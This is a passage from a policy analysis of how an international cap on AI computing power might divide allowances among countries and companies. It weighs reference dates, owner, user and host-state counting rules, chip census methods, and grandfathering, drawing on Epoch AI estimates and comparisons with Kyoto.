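Epoch AI estimates that the five leading US companies in data centres, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, together owned 63 percent of the world's AI computing power in the first quarter of 2024 and 71 percent at the end of 2025. Google alone had about a quarter of the total, or around 5 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The next table divides the same cap of 20 million by shares at the end of March 2024, the earliest date with a figure for all five. China's share on that date was 8.8 percent, counting only chips made for China.

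| | Allowances with a March 2024 date, million | Holdings at end of 2025, million H100e | Difference, million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 12.6 | 14.2 | −1.6 |
| China | 1.8 | 1.1 | +0.7 |
| Everyone else | 5.6 | 4.7 | +0.9 |

The early date would thus shift 1.6 million allowances away from the five companies. Less than half of those would go to China, and the rest would go to smaller cloud companies, carmakers, state-backed projects and (by this count) the owners of smuggled chips.

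Young companies in that group would still do badly. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, had about 44,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 852,000 H100e two years later. With a reference date at the end of 2023, it would receive about 560,000 allowances, a third less than it needs. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, opened its first large data centre in 2024, so it would get almost no allowances for the roughly 550,000 H100e it had by the end of 2025. These figures count chips by owner, so OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all of theirs, do not appear.

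American companies would therefore disagree among themselves about the date. The ones that bought early and then slowed down would want 2023, and the fastest builders would want the latest date they could get.

### Figures from late 2026

Growth has slowed slightly since the 3.3-fold estimate. Epoch AI now finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that total capacity grew 2.6-fold in the past year. At that rate, the 20 million H100e worldwide at the end of 2025 would have grown to about 50 million today.

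Early dates look even stranger at this size. In the third quarter of 2026, the chipmaker Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips totaling 2 million H100e, more than all the chips the world had bought by the end of 2023. With a cap of 50 million and an end-2023 date, each H100e owned in 2023 would entitle its owner to about 32 allowances.

Newer estimates of China's share use customs records and Chinese production instead of vendors' accounts. They put 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China makes itself. China's share is nearly twice the 5.4 percent in the first table, partly because the newer figure counts chips by location and the older one counts them by owner. But customs records can also catch chips that vendors' accounts miss. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page, China recorded $3.8 billion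 of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Adding smuggled chips to the sales data raises China's share to 8.7 percent, which is close to the newer estimate.

If the 10 percent figure is right, a 2023 date would leave China with hardly any spare allowances. China would have the surplus of 0.88 million only if smuggling is near or below the bottom of Epoch AI's range, or if the parties agree not to count smuggled chips.

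### How holdings could fall below the reference level

A holder could still have a surplus of the Soviet kind, by using less than it did at the reference date, but only if one of several events occurred.

The most predictable source of surplus allowances is the retirement of old chips. Chips last several years, and Epoch AI does not subtract scrapped ones from its count. If allowances depend on the count at the reference date, an owner keeps them after the chips are gone. With a recent date, this hardly matters at first. Even if owners had scrapped every chip sold before 2024, the loss would be less than 8 percent of the total at the end of 2025. But if a cap followed Kyoto's schedule, with five years of targets that began ten years after the treaty, most of the hardware in the original count would be gone before the cap ended. Owners that could afford replacements would use their allowances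 for new chips, while those that could not would have a surplus to sell.

Idle data centres are another possible source of unearned allowances. Companies had bought 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, and about 16 million of these were running if, as Epoch AI assumes, chips take three months to go from sale to operation. Allocating allowances by deliveries would therefore have granted about 4 million for chips that were not yet running. Most of those chips were probably running by spring, but if a project never got its power connection, its owner would hold allowances for chips that never ran.

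The failure of a single company would probably not create a surplus, because its chips would go to creditors or buyers, who would run them. A slump across the industry could leave chips idle, much as the 2008 financial crisis added to Kyoto's surplus. This would matter most under a cap on operations, since idle chips would still count under a cap on holdings. There is no sign of such a slump now, and Epoch AI says demand for chips still exceeds supply.

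Export controls could have the most lasting effect. Nvidia sold about 362,000 H20 chips in the first quarter of 2025, some 17,000 in the third and apparently none in the fourth. Huawei cannot fill the gap because it lacks high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory chips beside the processor. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled memory. With Chinese-made memory alone, the figure could stay around 1 percent through 2028. So far the controls have slowed the growth of China's computing power without reversing it. If they held and China's existing chips wore out faster than it could replace them, its holdings would fall, and a recent reference date would give it surplus allowances as well.

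### Russia's hardship argument and China's

Russia defended its surplus by pointing to the hardship of the 1990s, which it said had earned it room to grow. China could make a similar case about computing power, though this is inference, since the United States and China are not negotiating over shares of a cap. China could argue that it holds few chips because the United States refused to sell them, and that a reference date after October 2022 would turn a foreign government's trade policy into a permanent quota.

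This argument is stronger than Russia's in one way, because the United States would be imposing the controls while negotiating the cap, whereas the other parties to Kyoto did not cause the Soviet collapse. Good evidence also suggests that Chinese companies would have bought more chips. IFP, an American think tank that favours tighter controls, reported in 2025 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had orders pending for more than 1.3 million H20s, worth over $16 billion, and Washington restricted their sale soon afterwards. By Epoch AI's conversion, those orders amount to about 190,000 H100e, or 18 percent of what China legally held at the end of the year. IFP also quotes the head of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, as saying that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", not money.

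But the shortfall is partly China's own doing. The United States lifted its restrictions on H20 chips in July 2025, and China then restricted imports itself. An American negotiator could add that the controls were a security measure, and that nobody owes China allowances for chips it never had, whereas Russia had emitted the gases for which it received credit.

The Chinese argument implies a date before the controls, such as September 2022, but the data are too incomplete to use one. Epoch AI's table shows only about 192,000 H100e sold worldwide by then, and it includes no Google chips and no sales from before 2022. China's share would be between 10 and 19 percent, which would give it 1.9 million to 3.9 million allowances under a cap of 20 million. Each H100e would bring 104 allowances. Most of the chips sold by then were A100s, which count as a little under a third of an H100e each, so a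 dispute over who had bought 10,000 of them would affect about 330,000 allowances.

As with Russia, hardship is a much stronger reason to give China room to grow than to let it sell spare allowances. If export controls kept China from obtaining chips, it could use those allowances only by selling them to American companies.

### Stockpiling before a known date

Kyoto's base year was already in the past when delegates chose it, so no country could raise its allowance by emitting more. A future reference date for a compute cap gives every holder of computing power a reason to buy more before that date.

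Suppose countries A and B have 600,000 and 400,000 identical chips and agree to divide a cap of 900,000 in proportion to the number each holds on a date next year. If neither buys more, A gets 540,000 allowances and B gets 360,000. If A buys 200,000 more chips before the count, its share rises from 60 percent to two-thirds, and 60,000 allowances move from B to A. B can undo this by buying 133,000 chips. Both countries then have their original allowances, but together they have bought 333,000 chips that the cap will not let them use. The result would be worse under Kyoto's rule, because if each country received 90 percent of its own count, the same purchases would raise the cap from 900,000 to 1.2 million.

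The run-up to the American controls on memory exports shows how fast buyers can react. The controls took effect in December 2024, but according to IFP the plans had leaked nearly six months earlier, and Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*, which draws on the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts China's total stockpile at 13 million stacks of memory, of which Samsung shipped 7 million in the month between the announcement and the start of the controls. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* estimates that those 7 million were worth more than $1 billion and says that Chinese companies other than Huawei bought some of them.

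The whole stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. One month's purchases were therefore enough for some 860,000 chips, or about 660,000 H100e. All the chips made for China that Epoch AI counts up to that point total 480,000 H100e. Huawei still needed processors to go with the memory, so 660,000 H100e is an upper limit on the computing power the rush made possible.

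Buyers facing a count would have an even stronger motive to stockpile, since each chip would bring a lasting allowance as well as its own computing power. Stockpiling would also be harder, because finished chips with 660,000 H100e of computing power cost around $10 billion, not $1 billion, and manufacturers already sell everything they can make. In the short run, stockpiling would mostly push up prices and send chips to whoever could pay most. Nvidia and the big American technology companies would probably gain the most. Four of those technology companies together planned to spend $320 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025.

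Announcing the reference date in advance changes the outcome even if nobody stockpiles chips. At last year's growth rate, the world total rises by about 60 percent in six months, and the fastest builders gain share. The United States can also influence China's count, a power that no party to Kyoto had over another. When Epoch AI described its method in April 2026, Nvidia had American licences to sell its H200 chip in China but had not yet shipped any. Each H200 counts as one H100e. Allowing 500,000 of them into China before the count would raise the country's legal holdings by almost half from their level at the end of 2025, and blocking them would keep its share down.

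Fishery regulators have dealt with this problem for decades. When they divide a catch limit according to past catches, crews fish harder beforehand to build up a record. American regulators therefore often publish a "control date" early and warn that catches after it may not count. The warning takes little effort to issue, and it works without any agreement on how to divide the quota.

### Past, averaged and surprise dates

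The next table compares the options for China under the same cap of 20 million, counting only the chips made for it. The last column shows how many allowances China would have gained by buying an extra 100,000 H100e just before the end of 2025, if it had known about the rule in advance and nobody else had reacted.

| Reference | China's allowances, million | Minus end-2025 holdings, million | Gain from 100,000 H100e of late purchases |
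|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 1.97 | +0.88 | 0 |
| End of 2024 | 1.39 | +0.31 | 0 |
| End of 2025 | 1.09 | 0 | 94,000 |
| Average holdings, ends of 2023, 2024 and 2025 | 1.21 | +0.12 | 66,000 |
| Average share on the same three dates | 1.48 | +0.40 | 31,000 |

A past date completely removes the reward for stockpiling. But the older the date, the less it reflects the parties' current shares, and for computing power those shares change quickly. Kyoto's base year was seven years old when governments adopted the treaty. For chips, China's share fell from 9.8 to 5.4 percent by the legal count in only two years. A past date also lets every party work out what it would gain before it takes a position, which at Kyoto led to special base years for parties with a strong enough case.

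An average of several years, which some countries proposed for Kyoto, protects a holder from being penalized for one unusual year. When holdings grow rapidly, the method of averaging matters more than the number of years. Adding up each party's holdings over the three dates gives the last date about 70 percent of the weight, because most of the chips are recent. The resulting allocation and incentive to stockpile are close to those of a single late date. Calculating each party's share on each date and then averaging the shares gives all three dates equal weight. This cuts the gain from late purchases to a third but brings back much of the surplus that the early date created.

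The third option is to count computing power without warning. The reference date can then be as recent as the day before the announcement, so the figures are current and nobody has had time to buy more chips. Secrecy would be difficult, though. The US government could not keep its plans for memory controls quiet for six months, and a treaty would involve at least two governments, each in contact with its chip companies. Even without a leak, executives and researchers have discussed limits in public this year, and a company might rush to buy chips because it suspects that any day could be the reference date.

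A surprise count also has to reconstruct what everyone held on a date when nobody was counting. Epoch AI's experience suggests that a first attempt can be far off. In April it removed about 1 million H100e, around 5 percent of the world total, because it had failed to subtract Oracle's chips from a catch-all category (*Changelog*, 2026). The error was almost as large as all of China's legal holdings. Governments could demand sales and delivery records that outside researchers never see, but some chips would still be in transit. At the end of 2025 Nvidia had $21 billion of inventory, about 30 percent of its recent quarterly sales. More chips were with the companies that assemble servers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* database does not adjust for the time those chips take to reach their final owners.

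The control date used in fisheries combines the better features of a past date and a surprise date. Governments would announce at the start of talks that only chips delivered before, say, the previous month would count. Companies that believed the date would hold would have no reason to stockpile after that, but their belief would weaken as the talks dragged on. At current growth rates, the world's total computing power would rise almost sevenfold in two years, and the companies building fastest would press for a later date with a stronger case each month. If they expected to succeed, they would have a reason to stockpile again.

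For a cap between the United States and China, a control date followed by quick talks seems the least bad choice. It would probably suit the United States better, since by the legal count China's share has been lower at each later date. China would have reason to ask for something in return, such as a larger share than its holdings alone would give it or credit for chips it did not buy openly.

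## Deciding what a chip census counts and whom it credits

A chip census needs a reference date and a rule for assigning chips to countries. In Johor, Malaysia, ByteDance uses a cluster of chips supplied by the American cloud company Oracle. Depending on the rule, those chips would count toward the total for the United States, Malaysia or China. For China's total, the choice of rule matters about as much as the choice between a 2023 and a 2025 reference date.

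### Companies that own chips and companies that rent them

The simplest rule credits a chip's owner, because purchases leave invoices and appear in company accounts. But this rule would give almost nothing to OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest AI developers, which rented nearly all the computing power they used in December 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100e that month and Anthropic about 1.19 million. OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon.

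Suppose the cap is 20 million H100e and each H100e in the census earns one allowance. Crediting chips to their users would give OpenAI and Anthropic about 2.9 million allowances, or 15 percent of the cap, while crediting owners would give those allowances to the suppliers that own the chips.

Who holds the allowance would affect prices when leases came up for renewal. Suppose an H100 rents for $2 an hour without a cap, and the cap raises what customers will pay to $3. A cloud company that holds the allowance can charge the full $3. A customer who holds it can take it to any cloud company with idle chips, so competition should keep the price near $2. The extra dollar is scarcity rent. On 1.74 million H100e running all year, it comes to about $15 billion, compared with the roughly $50 billion OpenAI has committed to spending on computing power in 2026.

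Users are harder to count than owners. Developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so Epoch AI estimates their holdings from their electricity capacity and spending. Leases also change hands quickly. SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company, has begun renting some of its computing power to Anthropic and Google. A large owner may also be the biggest user of its own chips. Google DeepMind used about 1.58 million of Google's roughly 5 million H100e at the end of 2025. If the census credited users, Google would keep its credit for chips that run its other products but lose credit for those it rents out.

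### Countries where foreign companies build

A third rule credits the host state, which would have to pass the allowances on to companies, as European governments did with carbon allowances. The table shows how much the three rules can differ.

| Chips | Owner's country | User's country | Host state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle chips in Johor used by ByteDance | United States | China | Malaysia |
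| 15,000 Nvidia B200s that Tencent rents from a Japanese cloud company | Japan | China | Japan |
| An American cloud company's chips in Europe, rented to European firms | United States | EU countries | EU countries |

Europe would do better under a host rule than under an owner rule. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) puts nearly 5 percent of the world's AI computing power in the EU, compared with about 75 percent in the United States. Under a host rule with a cap of 20 million, the EU would receive about 1 million allowances. An owner rule would deny it allowances for chips that American companies have installed there. If half the chips were American-owned, the EU's allocation would fall to 500,000. A user rule could give Europe more than either, since it would also credit European companies for chips they rent in American data centres.

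A host rule most benefits countries that attract more foreign data centres than their own companies could build. The United Arab Emirates is planning a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and Negele and colleagues report that the country could receive permission to import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year. If they were all B200s, each equal to about 2.5 H100e, one year's imports would exceed the EU's allocation in the example above. American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). A host rule would also reward moving chips across a border just before the count.

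The United States wrote a host rule in January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) explains that it would have limited most countries, from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia, to advanced chips equivalent to roughly 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027. But chips owned by cloud companies the US government had vetted did not count against the host's limit, according to guidance from BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls. A separate clause, reproduced by CustomsMobile, barred vetted companies from placing more than 25 percent of the computing power they owned outside a list of approved countries.

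The rule therefore counted local companies' chips by host and the large American companies' chips by owner. A census that worked this way would give Malaysia no credit for Oracle's chips in Johor. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded most of it last month.

### Chinese companies that rent abroad

China would gain most if the census credited chips to their users. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the chips available to Chinese companies from four sources.

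| Source | Middle estimate, H100e | 90 percent range | Credited to China by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign makers | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | all three rules |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | all three rules |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | all three, if smuggled chips count |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | user rule |

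China would have about 1.8 million H100e if chips were credited to their owner or host, and about 2.8 million if they were credited to their user. Rentals are the least certain part. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, can only place them between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The upper figure is all the computing power that cloud companies could have rented out to anyone after supplying the leading American developers. The lower figure is the total of the deals that journalists and companies have reported, and King thinks the true amount is probably close to it.

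On 19 November 2026 the US government began to restrict these rentals. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence to supply advanced American chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip speed used in export controls. An H100 has a TPP of 15,840, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Tencent's deal in Japan is roughly 50 times as large. Data centres that already exceed the threshold must obtain a licence by mid-February 2027 or risk losing access to future exports.

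If Washington refuses most of these licences, China could lose much of the advantage of a user rule before any census takes place. According to the Carnegie Endowment, much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia is already reserved for Chinese customers under contracts of five to seven years, but those contracts would be of little use if the suppliers were not allowed to serve them.

The rule also assigns each customer a nationality, based on where the customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered, so a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese. BIS (2026) had already applied the same test to chip purchases in its guidance of 31 May. Washington therefore treats a chip that a Chinese company rents from an American owner as Chinese when it restricts access, but it would have good reason to prefer counting that chip as American, by owner, when sharing out allowances.

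Governments have to use the same rule to hand out allowances and to check who has used them. If a treaty credited owners but charged users, China would receive 1.8 million allowances and need 2.8 million. If it credited users but charged owners, China could sell a million surplus allowances without giving up any chips, and that surplus would be hot air created entirely by the treaty's wording.

### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

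The figures so far are all in H100e, a unit based on peak 8-bit speed. Google's TPUv7 chip, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100e. For chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses their 16-bit speed. The 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues instead defines one H100e as 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

The two definitions agree for any chip that, like the H100, runs twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit arithmetic. If a chip has no 8-bit mode, dividing its 16-bit speed by the H100's 8-bit speed gives it half as much credit as dividing by the H100's 16-bit speed. A treaty would have to specify which definition to use.

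A bigger problem is that a chip's usefulness depends on more than its peak speed. The H20, Nvidia's restricted chip for China, is slow at arithmetic but has fast access to a lot of memory, which helps when running a finished model for customers. ChinaTalk counts 1,495,352 H20s in China as 223,658 H100e, or about 0.15 each, but notes that an H20 is arguably better than an H100 for this work.

Converting by price gives a very different result. According to Epoch AI, China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, which works out to about $12,000 each. Scher and colleagues put the price of an H100 at about $31,000.

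| | Equivalent of one H20 | 1,000 H20s | All H20s in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| By peak arithmetic speed | 0.15 H100 | 150 H100s | 224,000 H100s |
| By price | 0.38 H100 | 380 H100s | 570,000 H100s |

The price comparison probably overstates the H20's value, because Chinese buyers could not legally buy anything better from Nvidia. But if a census rated chips by how well they serve customers, each H20 might count as a full H100, and the total would be about 1.5 million. China's share would not grow in proportion, since every other chip would have to be re-rated too.

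By contrast, a count based on rated speed probably overstates Huawei's chips. Their rated speeds add up to about 700,000 H100e, or half of China's legal holdings by ChinaTalk's count, but both ChinaTalk and Epoch AI warn that the chips may not reach those speeds in practice. If they reached only 70 percent, China's count would be 210,000 H100e too high. China's negotiators would therefore want a unit that gives weight to memory but uses manufacturers' speed ratings without adjustment.

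H100e also doesn't account for a chip's age or electricity use. A worn H100 earns its owner as many allowances as a new one, and the owner can later use them for chips that cost much less to run per H100e. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 draws about 1,470 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment, while a B200 draws about 2,080, or about 830 per H100e.

One alternative is to measure both speed and memory bandwidth, as American export rules have done since January 2026. Chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second qualify for case-by-case review for sale to China, according to the Compute Law Blog. The rules also cap shipments of each product to China at 50 percent of that product's shipments to American users (Federal Register (2026)), which avoids converting between different chips.

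A census has to add up different chips, so it must convert them to a common unit. If negotiators could not agree on how much weight to give memory, they might be tempted to let each country choose its own measure. Kyoto's negotiators similarly let each country choose its base year for industrial gases, which raised the combined baseline.

### Why owners might hide good chips and declare dead ones

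Whether owners would want to overstate or hide their chips depends on how many allowances each counted H100e brings. With a reference date at the end of 2023 and a cap of 20 million, each would bring 12.7 allowances, so owners would have a strong incentive to find old invoices and exaggerate their holdings. With a recent date and a cap set at half the current total, each would bring only 0.5. Owners who declared a working chip would then get half the allowance they needed to run it, but they could run a hidden chip without any, as long as nobody found it.

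A company gains by declaring dead chips, because they bring allowances and need none. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 H100e of working chips and 1,000 H100e of dead ones, and each counted H100e brings half an allowance. The honest company declares only its working chips, receives 500 allowances and runs 500 H100e. The dishonest company declares only its dead chips and also receives 500 allowances. It uses them to run 500 H100e of new chips while secretly running its 1,000 H100e of undeclared working chips, for a total of 1,500 H100e.

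**Broken and obsolete chips.** Scher and colleagues' draft treats a broken chip as working until inspectors certify its destruction. This makes sense as a way to prevent secret repairs, but basing allowances on the same count would reward owners for keeping scrap. Inspectors could register every chip and give credit only for those that pass a speed test, which would also show whether chips reach their rated speed.

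**Idle chips.** A speed test would not exclude a working chip that has no electricity supply. According to Epoch AI, CoreWeave had about 781,000 H100e running at the end of 2025, and about 852,000 including chips that were waiting for power. Counting only running chips would cut its allowances by 8 percent. (Epoch AI's account of the waiting chips is inconsistent. It estimates 79,000 of them, which would bring CoreWeave's total to about 575,000 chips, but gives the total as 520,000.) Excluding idle chips would also encourage owners to switch everything on for census day, whether or not they had work for it.

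**Ordered and undelivered chips.** Anthropic had almost no chips of its own at the end of 2025, but it ordered $21 billion worth of TPUv7s in late 2025 and early 2026. Epoch AI estimates that roughly 600,000 chips, or about 1.4 million H100e, are planned for delivery in 2026. Crediting orders would therefore make Anthropic one of the larger allowance holders instead of leaving it with almost none. It would also help Chinese companies whose orders Washington has blocked. But orders are easy to inflate and cancel. Customers cancelled or delayed some orders for Nvidia's GB200 after its server racks overheated. Delivery is a much safer test, though it penalises buyers whose orders are filled last.

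**Smuggled chips.** Owners of smuggled chips have additional reasons to hide them. Selling such chips is not a crime in China, according to Epoch AI, but a serial number could lead American investigators to the supplier. US prosecutors have already charged employees of the server maker Supermicro over $2.5 billion of servers. If the treaty gave no credit for smuggled chips, a Chinese owner would gain nothing by declaring them. Full credit would reward breaking American export law with one allowance per H100e. At Epoch AI's middle estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e, those allowances would make up about 3 percent of a 20 million cap.

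Smuggling could also lead a census to count chips twice. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The whereabouts of the other 50,000 are in dispute, and nobody has proved in court that they went to China. If they went there, a census based on invoices would credit them to Megaspeed, while one based on inspections would credit them to their Chinese holders. A census that used both would count them twice unless it compared serial numbers.

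### Why estimates of China's share range from 5 to 15 percent

Most of this range comes from differences in what researchers count.

| China's share of AI computing power | What the estimate counts |
|---|---|
| 5.4 percent | Chips sold legally to Chinese owners, including Huawei's, at the end of 2025 |
| 8.7 percent | The same, plus smuggled chips |
| About 10 percent | Chips that ended up in China since 2022, from customs and production records |
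| About 14 percent | All chips Chinese companies can use, including those rented abroad |
| 14 to 15 percent | A sample of AI supercomputers located in China |

The two highest estimates match only by coincidence, because one includes about a million H100e outside China and the other includes none. The sample of supercomputers is a weak basis for allowances. Negele and colleagues, who also use it for their figures on Europe and the United States, note that it covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputers and includes too many government machines. It also leaves out computing power outside supercomputers. The error could be in either direction, since the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese entries in Epoch AI's data on AI clusters as a lower bound because they include only verified systems. For chips physically in China, the best estimate is still the 9 or 10 percent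 on which sales data and customs records roughly agree.

China also publishes its own figures. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao 2025) reports an official total of 788 exaflops for June 2025, measured in 16-bit arithmetic. An exaflop is a billion billion operations per second. Dividing the total by the H100's 990 trillion operations per second gives about 796,000 H100e. This is close to 785,000, the midpoint between Epoch AI's figures for legally held chips at the ends of 2024 and 2025.

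The two agree almost exactly, but a full count should have been higher. Several hundred thousand H100e of smuggled chips were probably in China by then, and ChinaTalk attributes about 200,000 H100e to smaller Chinese chipmakers that Epoch AI's figures leave out. The official total may therefore have missed many chips.

A reader of ChinaTalk's estimate pointed to a government speech that put the total at 1,590 exaflops by the end of 2025. In 16-bit arithmetic, that is about 1.6 million H100e, twice the June figure. Epoch AI's count of legal chips grew by only about 40 percent over those six months, and the research firm IDC had projected an official total of 1,037 exaflops. Either the government began to include more machines or it switched to a different kind of arithmetic. If the speech referred to 8-bit operations, the total would be about 800,000 H100e. Under a compute cap, a change in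 counting like that could add 800,000 allowances, and other countries would need to see the records behind it, much as UN reviewers checked Russia's revised emissions.

The estimates for individual companies also vary in reliability. The table gives Epoch AI's 90 percent ranges for the end of 2025.

| | Middle estimate, H100e | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Owned by CoreWeave | 852,000 | 811,000 to 866,000 |
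| Used by SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |
| Used by OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Used by Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Used by Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Used by Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |

CoreWeave's range is narrow because the company publishes its electricity capacity and, for some years, its number of chips. DeepMind's is wide because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, its other products and its cloud customers. DeepMind's range spans 1.5 million H100e, more than China's entire legal holdings.

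Inspectors with access to buildings and contracts would do far better, and they could check what owners declare against electricity use. A large data centre in Texas has about 864 H100e per megawatt. At that ratio, CoreWeave's 850 megawatts would correspond to 734,000 H100e, within about 6 percent of Epoch AI's separate estimate of the chips CoreWeave had running.

Agreement between two rough estimates is less reassuring. A companion ChinaTalk article estimated that China would also need about 2.8 million H100e to train and serve its AI models, but it concedes that both figures could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

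### The inventory in the 2025 draft agreement

Scher and colleagues wrote their draft to prevent dangerous AI development, not to share out allowances, but it contains the most detailed plan for a chip census. The plan covers every group of chips with a combined capacity of more than 16 H100e, if the chips stand in the same place, share a fast network connection or work together. It would work as follows:

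1. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country finds all such clusters on its territory and moves them into declared facilities. Large data centres can stay where they are, under their present owners. Owners of small clusters may have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely.
2. By the same deadline, the country submits a register of each cluster's location, the type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available and the connections between them. It updates the register at least every 90 days.
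3. Inspectors compare the register with documents and with the chips themselves. They can also make challenge inspections of places that a country has not declared.
4. A country gives at least 14 days' notice before moving chips, and the agreement's technical body has to approve the move.

Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can already find data centres with 100,000 H100e, and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be hard to find. Governments would have to find the smaller ones through sales records, compulsory reporting, interviews with technicians and rewards for whistleblowers. In their draft, they also consider starting with the largest sites, with a deadline of 10 days for those above 100,000 H100e and another 30 days for those above 10,000. They warn that this would give countries more time to hide the rest.

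*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise relies on tracking chips through the supply chain rather than detecting secret data centres. A few companies make nearly all AI chips and can report how many they sold, which provides a check that Kyoto's inventories lacked. If production records show 20 million H100e and countries have registered 18 million, inspectors know that the other 2 million are missing, broken up or in clusters too small to register, but they don't know who has them.

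An allocator could count chips by host state on a recent date using the register alone. The register would not support the other rules, because the draft does not require it to list owners or customers. Counting by owner would require an owner column, backed by invoices and a test for the ultimate parent company. Counting by user would require leases, which cloud companies keep confidential. A cap on operations would require records of what each chip had done over a whole period.

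The register would also record only who holds each chip at the time of the census. Manufacturers could use the serial numbers to look up when they sold each chip, which would help reconstruct who held what at an earlier reference date. But chips scrapped before the census would be missing, and resold chips would appear under their new holders. The further back the reference date, the more the allocation would depend on company records that nobody checked at the time.

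## Allocation rules that reduce unearned gains

A census can establish who has which chips, but governments would still have to decide whether to allocate allowances in proportion to those holdings, a rule known as grandfathering. They could instead phase out the link to past holdings, tie allowances to current output, divide them by population, sell them, or combine several of these rules. Any alternative would have to win over the governments that benefit from grandfathering, which has more merit than its critics tend to admit.

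### The case for grandfathering

The practical argument for dividing allowances by existing holdings is that a cap needs the consent of the governments that could wreck it. The United States has about 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022. If it received far fewer allowances than it has chips, American companies would have to switch hardware off or buy allowances from abroad. Russia's behaviour over Kyoto suggests that a government with a veto will not join a treaty that costs it much. But China could also block a compute cap, and it would gain if holdings counted for less. The need for consent therefore supports giving each country enough allowances to keep it in the deal, but not necessarily dividing them strictly by holdings.

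Owners also have a moral argument, based on what they have invested. America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion this year on clusters of AI chips, according to Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy. *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights* (Bovens 2011) uses John Locke's theory of property to defend a similar claim about emissions. In Locke's theory, people acquire a right to common land by working it, provided they leave enough for others. On this view, countries have some claim to go on emitting if they built their economies on fossil fuels while the atmosphere still seemed to have room.

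The argument applies less well to chips. Chips have been scarce for years, so recent buyers did not leave enough for everyone else. And buying a chip gives its owner a claim to the chip, but not obviously to the value it gains when a treaty stops others from making more.

*Moderate Emissions Grandfathering* (Knight, 2014) argues instead from the cost of adjustment. Reaching a given low level of emissions costs more for a country that starts from a high one, so under several mainstream theories of justice it would get a larger allowance, other things being equal. Likewise, a cloud company with customers and long leases would lose more from a sudden cut than a company that never owned chips. The cloud company's case for a larger allowance weakens as its leases end and its chips wear out.

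It also justifies compensation only for actual losses, which may be much smaller than the value of the allowances. In *Impacts of Alternative Emissions Allowance Allocation Methods Under a Federal Cap-and-Trade Program*, Goulder, Hafstead and Dworsky (2010) modelled a US carbon market and found that giving away fewer than 15 percent of the allowances would generally protect profits in the most vulnerable industries. Giving them all away would substantially overcompensate those industries.

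### Rewards for building fastest

Suppose two AI companies each have 100,000 H100e. Over two years, one quadruples its holdings while the other buys nothing because it worries about the risks. If governments then give each company allowances equal to 90% of its current holdings, the first receives 360,000 and the second 90,000. The company that did more to make a cap necessary gets four times as many allowances. Early emitters of carbon dioxide could say they did not know about the harm, but some of the companies now buying the most computing power have themselves warned about the dangers of AI.

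An early reference date reduces this reward, but it gives surplus allowances to holders that have grown slowly since that date. It also lets private holders keep the scarcity rent on free allowances, and the European carbon market shows how large that rent can be.

### What free allowances earned European companies

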